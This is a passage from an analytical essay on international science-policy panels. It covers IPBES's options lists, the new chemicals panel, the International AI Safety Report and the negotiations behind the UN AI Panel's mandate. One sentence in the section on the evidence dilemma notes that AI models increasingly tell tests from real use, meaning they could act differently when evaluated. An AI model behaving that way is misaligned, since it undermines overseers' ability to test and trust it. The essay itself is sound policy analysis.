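Some of the experts had shortened the list of responses themselves. Just before the Convention's parties met in 2016, Lynn Dicks and colleagues published *Ten policies for pollinators* in *Science*. The first policy was stricter regulation of pesticides. They wrote the article under their own names because IPBES may not tell governments which policies to choose. It gave delegates a list they could read in a few minutes, but it is unclear how much it influenced the negotiations.

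### Has IPBES changed national policy?

The 2025 external review is the most thorough attempt to answer this question, but it does not measure IPBES's influence on national policy. Officials and supporters can report uptake in an IPBES database, which had 617 entries in October 2025. Stott and colleagues call the database invaluable for sharing experience but say it offers no consistent way to measure IPBES's contribution to policy. People choose what to report, and an entry does not show what would have happened without IPBES.

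They report that IPBES assessments triggered updates to the EU's list of invasive species, which would be a direct use of the findings. In Japan, officials cite the assessments when the cabinet approves the national biodiversity strategy, but those citations alone do not show that the assessments shaped the strategy.

IPBES's own indicators provide little evidence of its impact. The reviewers found that nearly 80% of the indicators for its support work, including policy support, counted activities or outputs, such as workshops and publications. Only one could be read, even broadly, as a measure of impact.

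The reviewers also surveyed 195 people and spoke to more than 110, most of them involved with IPBES in some way. These people know how the platform works, but many also have reasons to think well of it. In the survey, 91% agreed that IPBES provides policy-relevant information without prescribing policy, the highest score for any of its operating principles. But the reviewers wanted its work to be more specific and more relevant to policy, and some users called the summaries too long, complex and academic.

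IPBES may have trouble paying for improvements. It spends $7 million to $8 million a year, while its recent income has been between $4 million and $7 million. Even before the United States announced its withdrawal, the reviewers expected the platform's reserves to run out around 2028. In February 2026 governments ordered more work on the platform's future but left the decisions to their next session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026).

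### The trouble with a long menu

A government can welcome a list of 71 options without giving anything up. Suppose a country has a good flood-warning system and a weak pesticide law. Early warning and reducing pesticide pollution are both on the list, so the government can report that it is already carrying out one option, and the list gives it no reason to treat pesticides as more urgent than early warning.

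The summary's broadest claim has the same weakness. McElwee and colleagues write that the 71 options together would support all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and all 23 targets of the 2022 global agreement on biodiversity, which is unsurprising for such a wide list. They also find, more usefully, that 24 of the options each advance more than five goals and more than five targets. Those 24 could be the start of a shortlist, although this criterion favors options that do a little for many goals over those that do a lot for one.

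The summary also advises governments to combine options, because some work better together. The 71 options make 2,485 possible pairs and many more larger groups, which is too many to study them all. The summary gives four real cases as examples. In one, Paris and its public water company are spending €47 million to help farmers switch to less polluting methods, which makes the city's water cheaper to treat. This example is much easier to act on than "ecological intensification", the general option behind it, because another city can see who paid, how much, and what they got for it.

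IPBES replies that no single approach suits every country. McElwee and colleagues call the list a "menu of options" for governments to adapt, and stress that an option's success depends on local politics, society and ecology. In their road map for using the menu, officials and the people affected identify a problem, compare options and their side effects, and negotiate what to do.

This is a good argument against a global ranking, since better dam operation is a low priority in a country with few dams and choosing for governments would break IPBES's rules. It is a weaker argument for leaving out costs and decision-makers. IPBES could give a range of costs and say whether a finance ministry, a city or a water company usually makes a given choice, without telling any of them to act. It could also publish shortlists for particular goals, such as cleaner rivers without smaller harvests in a dry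 country. The cost ranges would often be wide, but they would still help a ministry see which options it could not afford.

Each country currently has to do this work itself. Stott and colleagues found that some lack the staff or training, so the countries with the least capacity probably benefit least from a long list of options. The reviewers suggested that IPBES involve the intended users from the scoping stage and encourage partners to produce national and regional versions.

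The IPBES plenary would not approve even the descriptions of the options, so it would be hard to get shortlists approved. IPBES could publish shortlists without approval, but governments could then disown them more easily. After IPBES and the IPCC held a joint workshop on biodiversity and climate change, the IPBES plenary thanked the organisers but did not welcome the workshop's report or even take note of it.

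### A chemicals panel with options in its mandate

The UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN member states, decided in March 2022 to create a similar panel for chemicals, waste and pollution. Under its resolution, *Science-policy panel to contribute further to the sound management of chemicals* (2022), the panel should look ahead for emerging problems, "where possible, proposing evidence-based options to address them". It should also assess current problems, where possible "identifying potential evidence-based options" for dealing with them. It must do this "without being policy prescriptive".

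This mandate is more explicit than IPBES's, and "proposing" options goes further than "identifying" them. The panel could propose options for a chemical that governments have not yet considered regulating. But "where possible" would let it leave options out, and the resolution does not call for comparing options or estimating their costs, so the panel could meet its mandate with another long list of options.

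Supporters and campaigners disagreed about how much a panel could achieve. Robert Watson, who has chaired both the IPCC and IPBES, said that their kind of assessment could easily be adapted to chemicals, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Another step toward global chemicals management*. In *UN Environment Assembly Moves to End Plastic Pollution*, published by the campaign network IPEN, Gilbert Kuepouo of a research centre in Cameroon said that governments had failed to act on chemicals, even when the science was solid, because they were unwilling. If Kuepouo is right, another synthesis of the evidence will change little, but a short set of options might do slightly more because it would show the public what a government had chosen not to do.

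The resolution left most of the panel's design to a working group, which hoped to finish by the end of 2024 but missed that date. Developing countries wanted the panel to help them build scientific capacity, and they succeeded in adding this function, which was not in the resolution. Delegates also disagreed about industry's role. The resolution calls for the panel to address conflicts of interest and to protect commercially sensitive information, and these aims can conflict when a manufacturer holds the only data on whether its product is toxic.

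Another dispute was whether governments could vote when they failed to reach consensus. At IPBES's session in Windhoek, Brazil had only one delegate, who could not attend two negotiations at once. On the last day, Brazil reopened the summary of a second assessment, which a working group had already agreed, and obtained four changes. The consensus rule protected a country that had missed the discussion, but it also let one government delay a text the group had finished.

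Governments founded the chemicals panel in June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay, and scheduled its first plenary for February 2026 in Geneva. It has not yet produced an assessment, so governments have had no options from it to adopt. IPBES took almost four years from its founding to approve its first assessments. At that pace, the chemicals panel would publish its first options in 2029.

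## The International AI Safety Report, which makes no recommendations

Governments took more than three years to found the chemicals panel after deciding to create it. The first international assessment of AI risks took about six months, mainly because governments did not negotiate its text. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that the British government set the procedures alone and gave Bengio full editorial control. An interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

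### A text that governments cannot veto

A team of more than 30 people writes the report, according to its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, campaign groups, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report.

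The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD helped nominate its 96 experts, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. According to Bengio's website, 29 countries and the same three organisations nominated members of its panel.

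In October 2025 the report's team published a short update on new capabilities and risks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". A second update, on managing the risks, followed before the 2026 edition. That edition was soon out of date too. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

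The report's speed and independence reduced its political support. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They proposed a quick expert report on advanced AI alongside a slower UN report that governments would help to write. Governments "backed" the 2026 edition by nominating a panel member, which commits them to very little. China, India, Saudi Arabia, France and Britain all did so, but a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

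Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Its Commerce Department had appeared in the 2025 edition, and American officials commented on drafts of the new one. They gave no public reason for declining. Unlike an objection at the IPCC, their refusal could not delay or change the text. But American developers produced nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, so the government with the most direct power over the industry has distanced itself from the report's evidence.

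In 2024, Ireland's representative objected to the interim version in a short published dissent, which "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues also consider the focus on risks a limitation, since many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits. The complaint was really about the assignment, because Britain had asked for a report on safety. Publishing the dissent was better than the IPCC's usual remedy, since readers could see both the objection and the passages it concerned. Ireland nominated a panel member again for 2026.

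The dissent matters more for policy options than for evidence. A government considering a limit on AI models needs to know what useful services it might lose, and a report on risks does not estimate those losses.

### Fifty-four measures

The 2026 edition states that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". Yet its long chapter on managing risks has tables listing 37 practices for companies and regulators, such as audits and whistleblower protection, and 17 technical safeguards. Each safeguard is listed with a benefit and a limitation, which is close to the form of a policy option. The practices appear in alphabetical order, so the tables do not show which ones matter most.

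The International AI Safety Report also passes on advice from other people, such as researchers' argument that outside auditing could help make up for the weaknesses of voluntary self-regulation. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised the report's team, said at a session of the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that each section ends with "some nods to policy", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). She thought the report was right not to go further.

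Two of the 54 measures show how far the report goes.

**Safety frameworks** are documents in which a company explains how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they are dangerous. Most contain "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor users. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

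There is some evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and released it with stronger safeguards. But the companies set the thresholds and judged the results themselves. The frameworks also differed widely in what they called for at the highest level of risk. OpenAI's called for a halt to development until safeguards met a stricter standard, while Nvidia's called for a detailed assessment and a committee's approval.

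The frameworks seldom include the kind of numerical limit on acceptable risk that aviation and nuclear regulators set, and no standard outside audit exists. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, and cover sexual images made without consent less. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the Delhi session that nearly every policymaker she meets is upset about such images. The frameworks could therefore work as intended and still leave unaddressed the problem that many governments most want to solve.

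Developers can filter training data to remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, before a model learns from it. The International AI Safety Report describes this as effective against some unwanted capabilities. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because it makes them harder to retrain for harmful purposes. It seems to work better for removing a whole field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow type of behaviour.

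Filtering training data is also expensive for very large datasets, and filters make mistakes, particularly with text in many languages. Whether a document is harmful can depend on who is using it. A model trained without virology papers may be of little help to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Outsiders struggle to check a company's filtering because developers disclose little about their training data.

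A legislator would learn a good deal from these accounts, but would need more before drafting a law:

| Still missing | Safety frameworks | Filtering training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What testing and delayed releases would cost companies and their customers | The price of filtering one large model, and the value of the knowledge it loses |
| Legal form | Whether to require companies to publish a framework, to obey it, or to meet thresholds that a regulator sets | Whether to ban certain data, require disclosure, or test the finished model |
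| Who must act | How large a developer must be before the law applies, and who audits it | Whether the duty falls on the original developer, on firms that adapt the model, or on those that supply the data |

The 2026 edition describes EU and Californian laws that already require companies to share information about risks, and says it is too early to assess their effect in detail. It also says policymakers face the challenge of deciding who is best placed to act. Leaving this open is reasonable for an evidence assessment, but it means every ministry has to work out the options separately.

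### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report mainly attributes the difficulty of AI policy to what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that can be hard to remove, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious risks.

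Early rules can also go out of date. Some laws impose duties on the developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A threshold based on the best evidence available could therefore miss some of the most capable models a few years later.

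Waiting also may not produce better evidence. Companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in use, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so another year of the same tests might not make a government any more certain.

Governments have options besides acting and waiting, neither of which is a good answer to the dilemma. They can pass a rule that expires unless they renew it, or one that takes effect only when a model crosses a threshold. They can also start with measures meant mainly to produce evidence. According to the 2026 edition, China, the EU and the United States have all called for such measures, including safety evaluations and incident reporting, and have begun to introduce them. A panel could compare these approaches by how easily a government could reverse them and how much it would learn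 from them.

A policy option can be useful even when the evidence is thin. As a hypothetical example, suppose a testing rule would cost $40 million a year and would prevent $300 million of harm a year if a particular risk is real. Experts put the chance that it is real between 5% and 30%. The expected benefit is then between $15 million and $90 million a year, so the evidence is too weak to establish whether the rule is worth its cost.

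An evidence assessment would report only the range. An options paper could add that the rule pays for itself if the chance is above about 13%, and that a reporting scheme costing $5 million might narrow the range within two years. The minister would still have to make a judgement, but would know what it depended on. This helps more when expert opinion varies widely, because the range alone then gives the minister little to go on.

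Bengio, who leads the report, made a similar proposal during a panel discussion in Delhi, though he did not set out a detailed plan. He thought policymakers needed more than evidence, and said that "scientifically grounded policy options" could fill the missing step between the report and political decisions. Economists and social scientists would help write the options, which would include doing nothing. He still thought the report had been right to start without recommendations.

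### Borrowed authority

In the same session, Bengio said that scientists who inform policymakers should claim only what they are totally sure about. Almost no forecast of what a law will achieve could meet that standard. A panel that wrote options would have to relax that standard, and readers might not notice. In the testing example, a minister could announce that scientists had set the threshold at 13%, without mentioning that it was based on a guess of $300 million.

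A weak policy option could do harm if a scientific panel published it. Teo warned that badly targeted rules can give citizens a false promise of protection, and people would be more likely to believe that promise if it seemed to come from scientists. If its options failed, the panel could also lose its reputation for reliable evidence. Pouget and colleagues want international assessments to stay neutral on policy, both to protect that reputation and to keep the assessments out of geopolitical disputes. According to Mila, the UN AI Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, also made no recommendations because it wanted to avoid becoming politicised.

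Bengio's public role makes this harder. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, and said he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair. Readers can accept that distinction when the report summarizes published studies, which they can check, but they would find it harder to accept if he had the final say over which policies the report listed.

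Governments can still borrow the report's authority even though it offers no policy options. On one web page, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no recommendations and also states that uncertainty about AI's future "highlights a further need" for policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. The advice is mild, but it is the department's own conclusion, and readers could easily mistake it for the scientists'. If a panel had written the options, it could at least have shown which parts rested on studies and which on judgement.

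The worry about borrowed authority is therefore a good reason to keep policy options out of the evidence report and to have people who know law and economics write them under a different procedure. It is also a reason to give break-even points instead of single predictions, because a break-even calculation shows readers which guess to question. It is a weaker reason to leave writing the options to ministries, which face the same uncertainty and have more reason to hide it.

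### Citation and influence

The report was on the programme at the Seoul, Paris and Delhi summits, and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, picked out model evaluations, capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical approaches. This suggests that a politician can draw a shortlist from a neutral list of measures, although endorsing measures in a foreword does not make them policy.

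Evidence that the report changed a decision is much harder to find, and the dates make some obvious candidates unlikely. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but the interim report appeared the same month, so it is unlikely to have given them the idea. In Delhi, Teo described a Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. Singapore passed the law in 2025, before the second edition, and she linked it to public anger about the images rather than to the report.

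The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a more plausible case. It covers several of the practices in the report, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. The EU published the code in July 2025, so the 2026 edition could only describe it. The first edition came out while experts were drafting the code, but Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups and could have contributed the same ideas without the report. Similarly, Rishi Bommasani worked on both the 2026 edition and an expert report for California.

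The priorities of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, also overlap with the report's. Its director, Adam Beaumont, told the Delhi session that cybersecurity and biological risks stood out to him, and the report covers both at length. But the institute also provides the report's secretariat, so the overlap could mean that the report shaped the institute's priorities, that the institute's staff shaped the report, or that both drew on the same research.

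The phrase "evidence dilemma" may be easier to trace than any policy because it is distinctive. A Brookings (2026) briefing on that summer's AI summits notes that the UN AI Panel restated the dilemma in July 2026. This is conceptual use, although here too Bengio was involved in both the Report and the Panel.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research topics from a conference of academics, companies and officials, is the clearest documented reuse of the International AI Safety Report. It openly draws its proposals from the report and other recent frameworks. It could help governments decide which safety research to fund but does not bind them to fund any. Four of the 14 members of its steering committee, including Bengio, also chaired or advised the 2026 report. That report repeatedly cites the previous edition of the Singapore Consensus,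 so some of their apparent agreement comes from the same people consulting each other's work.

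## How the UN's AI panel got its mandate

Britain could set the rules for Bengio's report by itself, but the UN AI Panel needed the agreement of the General Assembly, which has 193 members. In September 2024 the members decided to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy, and they negotiated the panel's mandate from January to August 2025. By then researchers, companies and campaigners had proposed several designs, which differed mainly on how much influence governments should have and whether the panel should advise them on policy.

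### An IPCC without the governments

Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Computer scientists and researchers would run it, with no diplomats or political appointees. They would report on AI models' capabilities and risks, and on where the models might be in three years. Suleyman and Schmidt thought politicians needed to understand the technology before regulating it.

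Suleyman and Schmidt's article quotes the IPCC's mandate, which includes "options for adaptation and mitigation", but they wanted their own panel to make no policy proposals, to avoid conflicts of interest. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), which added five co-authors, described a body that would start with fact-finding alone. It would also "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions". A panel that did this would already have much of the material for a list of options, so the line between facts and policy was less clear than the proposal implied.

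The design also left out government approval of summaries, a source of the IPCC's influence because governments find it awkward to disown what they have approved. Bengio's report came close to what Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted, and the United States could decline to back it with few consequences.

Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the proposal, also had a stake in the result because both ran AI companies. The panel would have protected companies' intellectual property without proposing rules for them. There is a practical case for this, because companies hold much of the evidence and may not share it with a body they distrust. But companies would benefit if the panel never compared ways to regulate them, so they should not decide its scope.

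The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejected the idea altogether. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats three criticisms of the climate panel: that its reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It also warns that an AI panel could end up approving models before companies release them.

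Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Pouget and colleagues note that other critics accuse the IPCC of the opposite bias, saying it made its predictions too optimistic in order to reach a political compromise. Suleyman and colleagues explicitly ruled out regulatory authority, so their plan did not include pre-market approval. Groupthink is a more serious worry, especially for policy options, because experts who share assumptions may overlook an option. But abolishing the panel would not solve this problem, because ministries also choose their own advisers, usually with less outside scrutiny.

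### How much say should governments have?

Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to help write the UN's report because they thought officials who had negotiated the text would know each other, understand the findings and be more willing to act on them. The report would also cover AI's benefits. A body such as the OECD or the International Science Council could host the separate, faster report by scientists on advanced AI.

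A report that takes years to negotiate could describe AI systems that nobody uses any more. Pouget and colleagues accept that a state-led process would be slow and less independent, and rely on the second report to compensate. This approach suits some subjects better than others, because an assessment of what models can do goes out of date within months, while a comparison of ways to run an incident-reporting scheme could stay useful for several years.

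They also warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on risks by covering too much, and still lack the political support that comes from involving governments. The General Assembly then chose an almost purely scientific process, which resulted in two reports led by scientists and none that governments help to write.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, set out a compromise. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry would write an annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would then review it. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority.

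If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to support a change. A single government could not delete an option it disliked, as one often can at the IPCC, and the annual deadline would leave little time to stall. Morse and colleagues based the model partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, where elected councils of 35 and 36 states oversee technical work.

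However, 27 states could also replace an accurate finding with a false one. IPCC authors can at least object that a sentence contradicts their chapter, but under this plan a large enough majority could overrule the experts on the science itself. As a partial safeguard, the experts' working groups would publish their own drafts, which readers could compare with the final report. It would have been safer to let the council amend only a summary, or to require it to print the experts' wording beside its own.

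### Recommendations, options or neither?

The UN asked for written comments in February 2025. The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden wanted the most active panel. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum et al., 2025) called for the panel to make recommendations whether or not governments had requested them. Its annual report would include policy recommendations, and it would also produce six other kinds of work, including safety audits, quarterly guides to good practice and rapid briefings.

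Unsolicited advice is clearly useful because governments may avoid asking about their own failures. But the lab also wanted the panel to evaluate how well governance frameworks worked and to act as an "AI Accountability Board" that resolved disputes over issues like discrimination and privacy. Such a panel could recommend a rule, judge whether it was working and then settle a dispute about it. Each role would make it harder to trust the panel's independence in the others. The workload would also be heavy for 35 to 50 experts.

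The clearest request for policy options came from Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a research group in Washington. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, Nabil (2025) wrote that the panel should "present policy options that Member States can consider" rather than try to dictate outcomes, and that it should report disagreements among experts instead of only the majority view. Nabil suggested comparing different kinds of regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. That comparison is narrow enough for a panel to handle, and countries that have tried sandboxes could supply evidence.

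Nabil's position is notable because free-market groups are often wary of UN bodies. Someone who distrusts global regulation may see a list of options as a safeguard, since it leaves the decision with each country. But the panel needs to know about law and economics as well as AI to write such a list, so Nabil wanted its members to include experts in subjects such as comparative law.

Business groups mostly wanted to limit the panel to existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce was a partial exception. In its comments on the first draft, ICC (2025) suggested that the panel identify "challenges and proposed solutions", which is close to a request for options. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, would have let the panel recommend topics for the Global Dialogue, according to CCIA (2025), but that would have been advice on a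 meeting's agenda rather than on policy.

### Five drafts and a resolution

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. Their starting point, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), described assessments that could inform policy decisions, along with early warnings about new technology. It did not mention policy options or recommendations, and neither did the drafts that followed:

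| Text (2025) | Main product | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Annual report on research trends | Elect a 40-member advisory committee to assist 20 experts |
| First revision, 15 May | Annual "policy-relevant" summary report, plus thematic briefs | Discuss the panel's work and give input at a Plenary on AI, twice a year |
| Second revision, 4 June | The same, but "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Give views once a year in the General Assembly |
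| Third revision, 24 June | The same | Give views up to twice a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | The same, but with no special consideration for experts whom states nominate |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same | The same, with consideration for states' nominees restored |

The text therefore never included options, so nobody removed them. By contrast, the resolution behind the chemicals panel explicitly calls for it to identify options. The AI negotiators had seen at least two similar suggestions, from Nabil and ICC, and adopted neither. But they received many submissions and left out most of the proposals in them, so the omission is weak evidence that they opposed options.

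The largest changes came between May and June. The first revision would have created a Plenary on AI, a body under the General Assembly through which states could question and advise the panel. It would also have created an independent committee to appoint the members, with ten people nominated by states and ten chosen by the UN Secretary-General, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy.

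The second revision dropped both bodies and added the word "non-prescriptive", as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports. The Secretary-General would now propose all 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them. The drafts include no reasons for these changes, but governments may have traded a way to supervise the panel for an assurance that it would not tell them what to do.

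### The plenary that disappeared

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more influence over who was nominated. He says developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel that governments might use to influence the panel.

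Oweke took part in the negotiations on one side, and developed countries might describe their motives differently. But the drafts are consistent with Oweke's account. The plenary was added and later removed, and the clause on states' nominees was removed in July and restored in August.

A plenary would have given every country a formal role, including those with few AI researchers. Without one, a government that lacks well-known experts has little influence between the annual meetings. But the IPCC's experience in Berlin and its long dispute over timetables show how governments can use a plenary to weaken or delay a report. Developed countries also had less to lose from an independent panel, since many of the best-known AI researchers work at their universities and companies.

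Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary of states also sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. For the AI panel, governments could not agree on detailed rules and settled for what Oweke calls a "vague resolution". The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must work out its procedures with little guidance, which gives them unusual freedom to decide how the panel would choose options, estimate their costs and record dissent.

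Governments cannot strike options from the panel's reports, as they can from the IPCC's summaries, where this is the main weakness. But TEAP was useful under the ozone treaty because a group of governments regularly asked it specific questions, and the panel has no such group. A well-designed option that nobody requested may therefore arrive when no government is deciding the issue it addresses.

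### What the resolution allows

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel's assessments to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel can therefore compare studies of how AI laws have worked, and it could use published estimates to calculate when a rule would pay for itself. Commissioning new models of a proposed law's effects, as a TEAP task force did for HFCs, would be harder to justify. This limit matters because most AI laws are too new for researchers to have evaluated them.

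The panel must produce one annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The IPCC's reports and the chemicals panel's mandate include policy options despite similar wording. A government that disliked an option might object that the General Assembly would have mentioned options if it had wanted them. But the resolution does not forbid the panel to describe options, and the objection would be more convincing if negotiators had removed them from an earlier draft.

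The panel can also publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so it can take up a subject without waiting for a request, which is part of what the Umeå lab wanted. The resolution mentions the briefs in its description of the annual report, so the same ban on prescription probably applies to them. Policy options would fit better in a brief on a single decision, such as who should have to report AI incidents, than in a report covering the whole field. However, Oweke says the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and estimates of the options' costs and effects need more scrutiny.

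The co-chairs update the General Assembly and "hear views" up to twice a year. Governments can make suggestions at these sessions, but the resolution gives them no power to instruct the panel. In June 2026, the EU suggested nine subjects for briefs, including children, cybersecurity and the labour market (*EU Statement*, 2026). It also asked what the panel, which may not prescribe policy, would do when its findings "clearly point toward a needed governance response". Offering policy options is one way the panel could respond to such findings.

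The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary, but the meeting does not adopt binding rules. Under the fourth revision of the draft resolution, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for AI governance. The final resolution instead calls for consultations on "common understandings", which is a weaker goal.

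Of everything in the resolution, those consultations come closest to a negotiation in which states could use policy options. The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Its results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The panel has only a few months to publish options that could affect the common understandings.

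Military AI is outside the mandate. The third revision excluded it from the resolution, and the fourth extended the exclusion to the panel's activities. The boundary is awkward because armies and companies can use the same general-purpose models. For example, the panel could compare testing rules for civilian developers, but it would struggle to analyse an international limit on the most capable models, because that limit would achieve little if it exempted armed forces.

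The panel is also constrained by money. The UN has to support it and the Dialogue from "existing resources", although governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are public. The resolution provides no new budget for the economists, lawyers and time needed to compare policy options properly.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so governments could be deciding its future soon after reading the report. This gives the panel a reason to avoid controversial options until after the decision, but governments might also conclude from an unusually cautious report that they do not need the panel.

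None of the UN's 193 member governments has a duty to respond to anything the panel publishes. The resolution encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's work when they help countries build AI skills and infrastructure, but it places no similar expectation on states. In Britain, by contrast, ministers must reply every year to the Climate Change Committee's progress report. A national parliament could still require its own ministers to respond to each of the UN panel's reports, and it would not need the UN's permission.

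### The vote on the members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its record. When the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of panel members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way".

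The panel cannot regulate anyone or even recommend a policy, so the objection about authority does not fit the resolution well. Non-binding advice can still acquire legal force, as the IPCC's figures did in the Dutch Urgenda case. But an American court has refused to enforce governments' decisions under the ozone treaty, and it would have even less reason to enforce a report by 40 experts.

The complaint about selection has more merit. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and governments then voted on the Secretary-General's 40 choices as a single list. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, citing links to Russian institutions including a state-owned bank, but could not vote against him alone. The appointment committee in the first revision might have made the process easier to defend. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights group Global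 Partners Digital, had praised improvements in that revision but expressed serious concerns about where the negotiations were heading.

Britain's representative supported the panel but urged its members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures, according to the UN's account of the meeting. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that a vote had been necessary.

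The United States did not change its position. A week later, at the AI summit in Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

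American officials are more open to cooperation on specific dangers. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and the government was talking with its allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). NYU CIC also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. Options for sharing warnings about a dangerous model would fit this approach much better than options for a global regulator. Two American academics sit on the panel in a personal capacity, and US officials could use its work without endorsing the panel or acknowledging it as a source.

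## What the UN's AI panel has published and how governments have used it

The UN AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to Oweke's article, and released its Preliminary Report on 1 July. Forty people from 37 countries wrote the report, which has about 40 pages and more than 380 references. In September the panel published a brief on a single incident. The panel describes both publications as scientific and non-prescriptive, but the Preliminary Report includes some fairly direct advice alongside evidence and unfinished policy options.

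### Seven subjects and a loose consensus

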